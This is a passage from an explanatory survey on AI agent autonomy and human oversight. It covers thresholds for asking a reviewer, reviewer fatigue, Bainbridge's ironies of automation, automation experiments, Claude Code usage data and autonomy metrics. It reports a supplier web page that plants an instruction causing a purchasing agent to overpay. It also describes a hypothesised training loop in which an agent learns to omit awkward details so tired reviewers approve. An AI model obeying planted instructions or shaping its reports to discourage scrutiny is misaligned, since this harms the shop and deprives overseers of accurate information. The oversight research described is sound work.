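Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error and compared the result with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film task, which it had not seen in training. When they removed the hint, it made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic on it correctly. At a cost ratio of four, its share of correct choices fell to between 48% and 68%. The training had taught it to apply the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy, so a shop that used such an agent would still have to supply p from its own records.

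An agent may also fail to notice that it needs to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that a task requires, scores agents on whether they request it, and penalizes needless questions. Frontier agents passed 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Some went ahead confidently on false assumptions, and others detected their uncertainty but did not act on it. Rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for well-chosen questions improved both its questions and its results, so this judgment can be trained too.

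### A reviewer who misses errors

The threshold of 0.98 assumes a perfect reviewer. Suppose instead that the clerk catches only a share r of wrong refunds and still approves all the right ones. Asking now costs 2 plus the errors that get through, which is 2 + (1 − p)(1 − r) × 100. Acting alone still costs (1 − p) × 100. The agent should ask when

(1 − p) × 100r > 2, which is the same as p < 1 − 2/(100r).

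The table applies this to an agent that is right 97% of the time.

| Share of errors the clerk catches | Threshold | Cheaper choice | Expected cost per refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | Ask | 2 |
| 80% | 0.975 | Ask | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0.96 | Act alone | 3 |
| 20% | 0.90 | Act alone | 3 |
| 2% | 0 | Act alone | 3 |

When the clerk's catch rate falls to 50%, the agent should stop asking. It gains autonomy because oversight got worse, even though the agent is no better, so someone who saw only that it had stopped asking might mistake this for progress. The shop now pays 1 more per refund than it did with a perfect clerk.

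The formula gives the correct answer for the two options it compares, asking this clerk and not asking, because a check that catches half of a 3% error rate is not worth 2. But the shop could also train the clerk or show them the order record beside each request. If that raised the catch rate from 50% to 100%, it would save 1 per refund, so it would be worth doing at any cost below that. A threshold based on the current catch rate does not take this option into account.

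Clerks also refuse some correct refunds. If this clerk catches half the errors and wrongly refuses 5% of the correct refunds, each of which would have earned 10, the threshold falls further, from 0.96 to about 0.95.

The threshold for asking depends on whether the helper checks the agent's answer or starts afresh. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one, which solves it with probability q regardless of how the small one was doing. At the end of the task, the small model should hand over when its own chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where γ is the cost of handing over. With the refund costs and a helper that is right 97% of the time, this threshold is 0.95. With a checker who catches 97% of errors, it is 0.979, almost the same as the 0.98 for a perfect helper. The threshold is lower for a helper who starts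 afresh because they can replace a right answer with a wrong one, while a checker who misses an error leaves the answer no worse.

Shaikh's agent can also hand over partway through a task. Handing over early avoids the remaining steps, but waiting gives more evidence about whether the agent will succeed. Shaikh proves that the best policy still uses a threshold at each step, though the threshold changes as the work proceeds. He also proves that how much worse the agent does with an imperfect estimate is limited by how badly calibrated that estimate is. The helper in this work is a machine that never tires, so only the arithmetic applies to human reviewers.

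A person's catch rate may depend on how much effort they choose to put into checking. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI unchecked, or delegate it and decide how thoroughly to check the result. The worker delegates without checking when checking isn't worth the effort to them and delegating is still better for them than doing the task by hand. If the clerk has to read each request but the shop bears the loss from a wrong refund, the catch rate that suits the clerk may be well below the one that suits the shop.

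### Each question tires the reviewer

So far, the clerk has caught the same share of errors no matter how many questions arrive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops that assumption. The reviewer in its model catches every error up to a capacity of C reviews. Each further review lowers the catch rate by 2 percentage points, down to a floor of 20%, so the catch rate now depends on how often the agent's policy has it ask.

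Suppose the refund agent handles 100 refunds a day, 90 with a matching order record and 10 without, and the clerk's capacity is 10. If the agent asks only about the unmatched refunds, the clerk catches every error among them, and reviews and missed errors together cost 110 for the day. If it asks about all 100 in random order, the clerk's average catch rate drops to about 44%. Of the day's 5 wrong refunds, 2.8 get through, and the total cost is about 482, barely less than the 500 it costs never to ask. With a tireless clerk, asking about everything would cost 200.

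The cost of a question therefore includes the later errors that the clerk will miss because of it. Suppose the clerk has just reached capacity and ten unmatched refunds, each 41% likely to be wrong, are still to come. One more question lowers the catch rate for each of the ten by 2 percentage points, which adds an expected cost of 10 × 0.41 × 0.02 × 100 = 8.2. This raises the cost of the question from 2 to 10.2 and lowers the threshold for asking it from 0.98 to about 0.90. After the last unmatched refund of the day, an extra question has no such effect. The best threshold thus depends on how many questions the agent has already asked and on what is still to come.

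Turan tested the idea on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. The actions were chosen mostly because they were hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should never run. Simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and actions that scored above a cut-off went to the simulated reviewer. The best cut-off was the one that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

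| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything goes for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending about two-thirds of actions for review is safer than sending all of them. The best policies still send many actions, about 80 when the reviewer's capacity is 10, because even an exhausted reviewer catches some errors and no one catches the errors in actions that skip review. The table counts only dangerous actions and ignores the reviewer's time. Accounting for that time would lower the best share.

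Turan acknowledges that this shape follows from the assumed fatigue curve. No person took part in the simulation, and the score used to pick actions was weak on such hard cases. With a tireless reviewer, the lowest-cost policy would have been to send almost every action for review. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, which is optimistic, so real reviewers would probably let more through. It supports the claim that, if reviewers tire in roughly this way, asking more questions makes a system less safe beyond some point, but that point is unknown for any real team. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides some evidence of decline in practice, reporting that approval rose and scrutiny fell among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents.

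A second measurement casts doubt on the idea of a catch rate. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules, and label the same 125 actions as each. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. If reviewers disagree that much about what counts as an error, r depends on whose labels define it. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these imitations did. Refunds are an easier case, because an order record can often show who was right.

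Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their simulated expert's accuracy rises at first and then falls. On one curve, it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and then drops towards 50%. The method uses a Markov decision process whose state includes the number of cases the expert has judged so far, so the system can learn to save the expert for hard cases and to stop sending cases once the expert is worn out. On image-classification tasks, it did better than methods that treat the expert's accuracy as constant, even with experts whose fatigue patterns were not in its training data. However, all of these experts tired in the general way the method assumes, and all recovered completely overnight.

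### Several agents and one person

Besides taking time to answer, a question can tire the reviewer and delay other questions in the queue. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study several agents that share one person and lack some piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for an order. Each agent can search old records for the answer, ask the person, or get on with work that does not depend on it. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. If the person is available half the time and two stalled tasks have delay costs of 4 and 1 per period, answering the urgent one first makes the other wait two extra periods on average. Sharing the person therefore adds a delay cost of 2, on top of the time spent answering.

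Whether an agent should ask depends on more than its own uncertainty. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the records contain the answer with probability 0.5. An agent with no other work should search the records first and ask only if it finds nothing. An agent with one unit of other work left should ask at once and work while it waits. The second agent needs the person's answer 75% of the time and the first 50%, although they are equally uncertain. A manager who rated agents by how rarely they ask would give the second agent a lower rating even though it followed its best plan.

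The best order for answering questions can also change when a new one arrives. In another example, the person should answer task A before task B when those are the only two. If a third task that only the person can resolve joins the queue, B should go first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free for the third task. A score based on each task alone therefore can't always pick the right question. Wang and colleagues instead estimate how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method's cost was on average 18–31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask, and came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost. The method requires the probability that each search will succeed, which a real office would have to estimate.

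### What share of actions to leave unreviewed

A manager may prefer to set one figure for the whole operation, the share of actions that nobody reviews. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use this share, a, as their measure of autonomy. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = (1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa),

where c is again the cost of a review and h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action when nearly everything else is reviewed. The number β measures how errors spread. Their example is a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a planted instruction to ignore a rival's quotes. It then overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order. If nobody reviews anything, a is 1 and the harm per action grows from h to h(1 + β).

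The slope of the cost curve is

−c + h + 2βha.

When β is above 0, the slope rises with a, so the cost is lowest where the slope is zero:

a* = (c − h)/(2βh).

This value is a possible share only if it lies between 0 and 1. If h is at least c, the slope is never negative and the shop should review everything. If h is at most c/(1 + 2β), the slope is never positive and it should review nothing. Between these limits, it should review only some actions. If errors do not spread, β is 0 and the middle range disappears, so the shop should review either everything or nothing.

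With β = 1.5, the best shares are:

| Harm per unreviewed action ÷ review cost | Best share to leave unreviewed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 100% |
| 0.30 | 78% |
| One third | 67% |
| 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.80 | 8% |
| 1 or more | 0% |

Darapaneni and colleagues give 0.78 as the best share when the harm is a third of the review cost, but that figure is for a ratio of 0.3. They also write that full autonomy is not worthwhile in this range, which is true only when the ratio is above the lower limit, here 0.25. The best share is sensitive to the ratio, changing by 11 percentage points when the ratio goes from 0.30 to 0.33.

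For the original refund agent, the expected loss from an unreviewed refund, h, is 0.05 × 100 = 5, and the cost of a review, c, is 2, so the shop should review every refund. If the agent is right 99% of the time, h falls to 1, and the agent should act alone as long as its mistakes don't spread. But if the agent copies uncorrected mistakes as precedents, and the strength of that effect, β, is 1.5, the shop should leave only a third of refunds unreviewed. This costs an average of 1.83 per refund, compared with 2 for reviewing everything and 2.5 for reviewing nothing.

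The formula treats all actions alike, which matters more than the exact value of β. Suppose the shop leaves 90% of refunds unreviewed and errors do not spread. If the 90% are the refunds with a matching record, the cost is 1.1 per refund. If the agent picks them at random, a is the same but the cost is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7. A shop would do better to apply the formula to each kind of refund separately, and Darapaneni and colleagues likewise arrive at a schedule by type of action. The law requires review for some types whatever the cost, and the number of available reviewers limits how many actions can be reviewed. Darapaneni and colleagues add that nobody has yet measured h or β in a real deployment, so for now the formula can show which way the best share moves but not its value.

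*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) reaches similar conclusions without assuming a specific shape for the curves. The best level of automation falls when failures are more likely or more severe, when the spread of harm rises more steeply with automation, and when oversight costs less.

### Time between checks and taking back control

An agent that needs little review today may need more later, as its data or its customers change. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, estimates how long a system can run before someone has to step in. The formula takes the highest quality the system can sustain, subtracts the quality its users require and an allowance for the complexity of the work, and divides the result by the rate at which quality drifts down. In a reconstructed software workflow, the sustainable quality is 0.86, the requirement 0.75 and the allowance 0.046.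 This leaves a margin of 0.064, so with a drift of 0.012 per period the system can run for about 5.3 periods. The drift is hard to measure because reviewers' corrections hide it. At one stage of the same workflow, 62% of the output is right before correction and 90% after, so a manager who sees only corrected work could miss a serious decline. Azevedo therefore recommends recording results both before and after review. The theory has been tested only in simulations built on its own assumptions, and even there the formula overestimated the safe running time by about 20%.

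Errors may also come in clusters rather than build up steadily, for example when an agent misreads a test result and bases its next three edits on it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the chance of another. A supervisor decides how intensively to check and how urgently to take control or give it back, and pays a fee for each handover. Records of coding agents give the model some support, since a version that used earlier errors predicted later ones better than a version that ignored them, though the test sessions contained only 52 incidents. In simulations, a learned policy that switched between human and AI control scored better than leaving either in charge throughout. When the simulated project began under AI control, the human was in charge 46.4% of the time in the standard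 case, 0.9% if incidents triggered half as many others, and 73.6% if they triggered 50% more. The human's fixed running cost had a similarly large effect, since raising it from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees each incident promptly and that checking can stop one error from leading to the next, and the policy depends on both assumptions.

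## What happens to supervision as autonomy rises: experiments and usage data

Most models of oversight give the reviewer a fixed catch rate or an assumed fatigue curve, but real supervisors might get worse at catching mistakes because the machine does more of the work. Suppose the refund agent improves from 95% right to 98% right, and the clerk, who now sees few mistakes, goes from catching 80% of wrong refunds to catching 50% (the catch rates are invented). Before the change, 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of all refunds were wrong and got past the clerk. Afterwards the figure is 0.02 × 0.5, also 1%, because the clerk's decline cancels the agent's improvement.

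### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this kind of decline is built into the way engineers automate. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. In a process plant, that person usually watches the automatic controls and takes over when something goes wrong. Takeovers tend to happen when the process is behaving strangely, so they demand more skill than ordinary operation, but they are rare, so the operator has had less practice.

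An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, but one who has spent months watching a screen may overshoot and make the process swing around its target. The operator then cannot easily tell whether odd readings come from a fault or from their own corrections. Knowledge also fades with disuse, and operators who only monitor a plant lack an up-to-date picture of its state. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone responding to an alarm has no such time. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

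According to the laboratory studies Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can watch a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. Alarms can replace this watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a computer is used because it decides faster and better than a person, nobody can check its decisions in real time, so the person monitoring it can only judge whether they look acceptable.

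Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators rarely get to intervene. Bainbridge drew on industrial examples and earlier studies but did not estimate how fast skill fades or how much of the loss is due to automation.

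### Eighteen experiments

A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments to test a related claim, that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves results while the automation works and makes them worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues named this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder, as they explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

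Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation, which the meta-analysis ranked. A condition ranked higher if it automated a later stage of the four-stage model, more of the stages, or the same stage to a higher level. This rule cannot rank a design that automates a later stage to a lower level against one that automates an earlier stage to a higher level, but none of the experiments included such a pair. The meta-analysis also ranked the results, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. It then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how well they agree, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

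| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. The result for situation awareness was barely statistically significant, and the result for workload was not significant. Tau depends only on the order of the results, so a value of −0.34 means that recovery tended to be worse with more automation, but it does not measure how much worse.

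The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared aids that only analysed a situation with aids that also helped to choose the response. Tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, both by the same three researchers in Berlin, so it is weak evidence for keeping people choosing actions themselves.

In an experiment reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) asked 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, in which valves and sensors sometimes failed. Some students worked by hand and the others had one of three aids. The simplest aid diagnosed the fault, another also listed the steps to deal with it, and the most automated one carried out those steps once the student confirmed them,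 which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. Students with an aid performed better and reported less workload. Only those with the most automated aid had trouble when they had to go back to working by hand.

Students failed to check the advice properly whichever aid they had, so uncritical trust followed a different pattern. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies of similar tasks in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, mostly without verifying it. Participants who had never seen the aid fail in training relied on it more. Giving the refund agent a smaller role might therefore preserve the clerk's ability to take over without making the clerk more likely to question a false summary.

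People sometimes took over better after using more automation. In another experiment with a life-support simulation, they recovered better after using an aid that acted unless they vetoed it than after using one that only recommended actions. They apparently spent more time checking the first aid's diagnoses. But the cause is uncertain, because the veto had a fixed time limit and participants improved with practice.

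### Nuclear crews and the dispute over them

Most of these participants were students with a few hours' training. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. They compare those four to their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators. The table gives tau for each experiment, with a dash where there was no result.

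| Participants | Routine performance | After a breakdown | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing drones | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Military personnel scheduling several drones | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – | – |
| Nuclear operators | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |

The five experiments don't show the expected pattern. Automation improved routine performance in only one and never reduced situation awareness. But only one has a result for performance after a breakdown, the outcome that matters most for oversight. A zero means only that no difference was statistically significant, and the drone-routing experiment had just six participants. Metzger and Parasuraman's result counts as a zero, although some of their controllers overlooked a conflict that the program had failed to flag.

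Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. Eight crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with software that automated them to one of three degrees. Situation awareness rose with automation, but the expected effects on workload and the crews' handling of failures did not appear.

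Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The failure was a valve that did not close, while the procedure software went on working. Software that helps people manage faults could well improve their response as long as it does not fail itself.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators how important various readings were, when it should have asked what the readings were at the time.
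- The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between routine and failure performance.

In their answer, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each point and kept their sceptical conclusion.

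The objection about the valve matters most for AI agents, because an agent can itself cause the error. The nuclear crews were in a similar position to a clerk whose agent helps sort out a bank's failed transfers. The experiment with them provides little evidence about whether a clerk would notice that the agent had approved a fraudulent refund. The student experiments are closer to that case but involve people with far less training. More automation does seem to make novices worse at taking over from a failed aid in simple tasks. The experiments neither establish nor rule out this effect for trained professionals.

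### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's study of usage records from its AI agent Claude Code also measured how long each turn lasted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

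The increase stayed smooth when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause, and that users were probably also trusting the agent more and giving it harder work. Duration is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same unsupervised work in less time.

Experienced users let the agent act without approving each step more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns. Interruptions should have fallen if each gain in autonomy meant an equal loss of oversight. Anthropic attributes the increase to a different way of supervising: new users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

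The total amount of checking may still have fallen. If a turn contains ten actions, a user who approves each one makes ten checks per turn, while a user who approves automatically and interrupts 9% of turns visibly steps in about once every 11 turns. Many interruptions are not corrections. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

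Both figures may have risen for other reasons. Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so beginners start with it whether or not they would have chosen it. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have always differed from those who leave after 50. The study's main gap for calculating the value of oversight is that it counts interventions but not the errors users missed, so readers cannot calculate a catch rate from it.

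Some of Anthropic's internal figures are more informative because they include results. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Neglect alone would not explain both changes. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees are not typical users.

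Anthropic also sampled individual *tool calls*, or single uses of a tool by an agent, from other companies' software that runs on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This looks more like a trade-off, with less supervision where the work is hardest. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are uncertain, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, and Anthropic could not see later reviews in customers' own systems. Only 0.8% of all sampled actions appeared irreversible, so in most cases a later review could still help.

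The agent also limits its own autonomy. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation before acting. Oversight therefore depends partly on the agent's judgment of when to ask, and the study did not test whether it asked at the right moments.

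A later report by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It builds on the earlier measures to examine whether people without formal coding experience can direct the agent through complex technical work. It also reports average use of 20 hours a week, enough that any effect of long use on users' own skills would matter.

### Estimating autonomy from code

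Few outsiders can see usage records like these. Cihon and colleagues tried to estimate autonomy without them, by reading the code that connects a language model to its tools. This is cheaper than running an agent and avoids the risk that it does harm during the test. They gave each program a low, middle or high score on five attributes:

| Attribute | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
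| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration (how agents interact) | Fixed sequence | No set end |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, mostly by looking for particular settings. Eight applications scored high for actions. Seven scored high for human involvement, where a high score means that at least some agents ran without consulting anyone. None scored high for observability, because all of them kept some kind of record.

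The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a score of 0.64 (1 is perfect), but their score for actions was only 0.30. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software, which makes it hard to tell from the code what an agent can do. Raters also disagreed about observability, because a log that helps a developer fix bugs may be useless to an ordinary user.

Even a correct reading of the code can mislead about how closely a person supervises an agent. A developer can configure an AutoGen agent in "always" mode to continue if no answer comes within a set time. The person then has only a chance to object, as at level 6 of the ten-level scale. Another program may consult its user through one agent while several others work unsupervised. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one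 that needs it for every mouse click. They suggest the answer depends on which actions need approval.

Inspecting the code could confirm that the ask-first refund agent has a step where it waits for a clerk, but it could not show whether the clerk reads the request or how the agent responds to unusual messages. It would also miss the difference between beginners and experienced users of Claude Code, who run the same product but supervise it differently. Code inspection is therefore most useful for finding agents that nobody could stop or observe, and for monitoring the default settings that developers adopt. Cihon and colleagues found that most applications kept AutoGen's defaults.

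### Do agents weaken the people who oversee them?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that overseeing an agent gradually weakens the abilities people need to oversee it. Besides doing their own work, users have to approve steps, follow a long plan and foresee side effects. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users tire of approving requests and start taking shortcuts. As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

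In a position paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite a study in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers also felt distant from code they had to review. The paper's evidence from other activities includes studies of automation and generative AI that report weaker critical thinking and a loss of skill, and an essay-writing experiment that found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who used a language model. That experiment did not test whether participants had become worse at supervising an agent. The paper reports no new experiment, so it makes a decline in people's ability to supervise agents plausible without showing how large it is or how long it lasts.

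The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human approval. A tired overseer approves a confident, fluent summary more readily than a careful overseer would, so training on those approvals could teach the model to write summaries that discourage scrutiny. For example, if the refund agent's developer counted every approval as a success, the agent might learn to leave awkward details out of its requests. The clerk would then miss more errors, while the approval record would look better. The individual links have some support, such as findings that users prefer models that flatter them, but the paper gives no example of a deployed system where the whole loop has been observed.

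Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. The second is that better explanations will help. They agree, but note that tired users may not read the explanations, and that a wrong one can increase misplaced trust. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that current laws and safety frameworks still require it, and that training on the approvals of exhausted overseers could make models worse. The reply about adaptation is the least secure, because experienced Claude Code users do change how they supervise, and nobody has yet measured whether they supervise better as a result.

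The proposed remedies fall into six groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own decision before they see the agent's |
| Decision design | Agents present related actions together, after software has checked whatever needs no human judgment |
| Behavioural monitoring | Managers look for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same |
| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the task without AI |
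| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, several people sharing long-running work |
| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise and do not gain from approving |

Making the clerk decide each refund before seeing the agent's proposal adds friction and raises the review cost from 2 to about 6, the cost of handling a refund from scratch. Even if the clerk were perfect, asking would be worth 9.5 − 6 = 3.5 per refund, less than the 4.5 from letting the original agent act alone. For refunds without a matching order record, where letting the agent act alone costs 41, the extra effort is clearly worthwhile. Friction therefore makes most sense for the riskiest actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi likewise reserve some forms of friction, such as prompts to state the basis for an approval, for high-stakes moments.

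Managers can estimate the catch rate, which is missing from the usage data, by planting known errors, called *canaries*, among the agent's proposals and counting how many the reviewer stops. If the shop plants 100 wrong refunds and the clerk stops 80, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 20 canaries and the same catch rate, the standard error would be about 9 points. The shop would have to make sure that planted refunds could not be paid. The estimate would be too high if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

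Bainbridge noted in 1983 that operators pay more attention when a display gives them more to notice, but warned that artificially increasing the computer's failures would make them distrust it. Canaries could likewise make a clerk distrust the system if the clerk did not know that managers had planted them. A clerk who did know might check more carefully during the test than on an ordinary day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that any such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that a measure of oversight can lose its value once people work to improve their results on it.

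## Can autonomy and oversight be put on one scale?

Permission settings, interruption rates and catch rates each measure one part of how a person and a machine share work. Someone choosing between two agents, or writing a legal limit on them, might prefer a single number for how autonomous each one is. Such a *scalar measure* needs a rule for combining the parts, and changing the rule can change which machine ranks as more autonomous.

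### Goals multiplied by uncertainty

Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, proposes an explicit formula. Antsaklis, a control engineer at the University of Notre Dame, calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties if it can achieve all the goals despite all the uncertainties, without outside intervention. For a car's cruise control, the goal is a steady speed, and the uncertainties include hills, gusts of wind and a cold engine. The level of autonomy is

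L = M_G × M_U,

where M_G measures the set of goals and M_U measures the set of uncertainties under which the system achieves them. M_G should reflect how many goals there are and how important and complex they are. M_U should reflect the number, size and frequency of the uncertainties.

A second version uses M_I, a measure of the outside intervention the system needs. Antsaklis assumes that M_I × M_U = 1, so that

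L = M_G / M_I.

A simple thermostat, for example, needs someone to change its setting at bedtime and whenever the house is empty. A smart thermostat detects both conditions itself, so it reaches the same goal with less intervention and has a higher L.

Under the definition, anyone who calls a machine autonomous must say what it can do alone and under what conditions. Antsaklis compares "autonomous" to "optimal", which is equally vague until someone specifies a criterion.

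The sets of goals and uncertainties are enough to rank some pairs of systems. If one system achieves every goal of another, handles every uncertainty the other can handle, and does something more, it is more autonomous under any sensible measure. But suppose one refund agent handles refunds and exchanges in English, and another handles only refunds but in English and Spanish. Neither covers everything the other does, so the sets give only a *partial order*, in which some pairs, like this one, have no ranking. Antsaklis acknowledges that comparison becomes harder when systems have different goals.

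Multiplying the measures ranks every pair of agents, but only once someone has chosen the weights. If each task and each language counts for 1, both agents score 2. If exchanges count for 2 because they are harder, the first agent leads by 3 to 2. If exchanges count for 1 again but Spanish counts for 3 because many customers write in it, the second agent leads by 4 to 2.

Multiplying the two numbers is a choice, and adding them can produce a different ranking. Suppose one system has 2 for goals and 9 for uncertainties, and another has 5 and 4. The second ranks higher if the numbers are multiplied, by 20 to 18, but the first ranks higher if they are added, by 11 to 9. Both rules agree with the partial order wherever it ranks a pair. Antsaklis presents the product as a simple relation and does not derive it, so it is unclear why doubling the goals should exactly make up for halving the uncertainties.

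### Two scores for the same car

In an appendix, Antsaklis applies the formula to the six driving levels. The goal at every level is to drive as well as a person in normal road conditions, so M_G is 10. For levels 0 to 5, he sets M_U at 0.1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. He then shows what happens if M_I is instead 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0.1.

| Driving level | Score from uncertainty | Score from intervention |
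|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

The levels are in the same order in both columns, but a level 4 car has 80% of the autonomy of a level 5 car in the first and 5% in the second. This difference matters when levels are averaged. Suppose half of a company's cars are at level 1 and half at level 5, while a rival's cars are all at level 4. The mixed fleet averages 60 and the rival's 80 on the first scoring, but 50.6 and 5 on the second. A tax on average autonomy would fall more heavily on the rival under the first scoring and on the mixed fleet under the second.

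The scorings differ because the second set of intervention values does not satisfy the assumption that M_I × M_U = 1. The product is 16 at levels 1 and 4, and 24 at levels 2 and 3. Antsaklis notes that the constant changes. Neither set of values comes from measurements of real cars.

The top score also depends on an arbitrary minimum for M_I. A car that never needed help would have an M_I of 0 and an infinite score, so the appendix uses 0.1 instead. If it used 0.01, level 5 would score 1,000 and the mixed fleet would average about 501. Engineers could count real interventions per thousand kilometres, but they would have the same problem with any car that needed none during the test.

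Antsaklis does not average the scores, and only their order matters for ranking the levels. However, someone who sees a score of 80 out of 100 may wrongly treat it as a percentage.

### Rival indices

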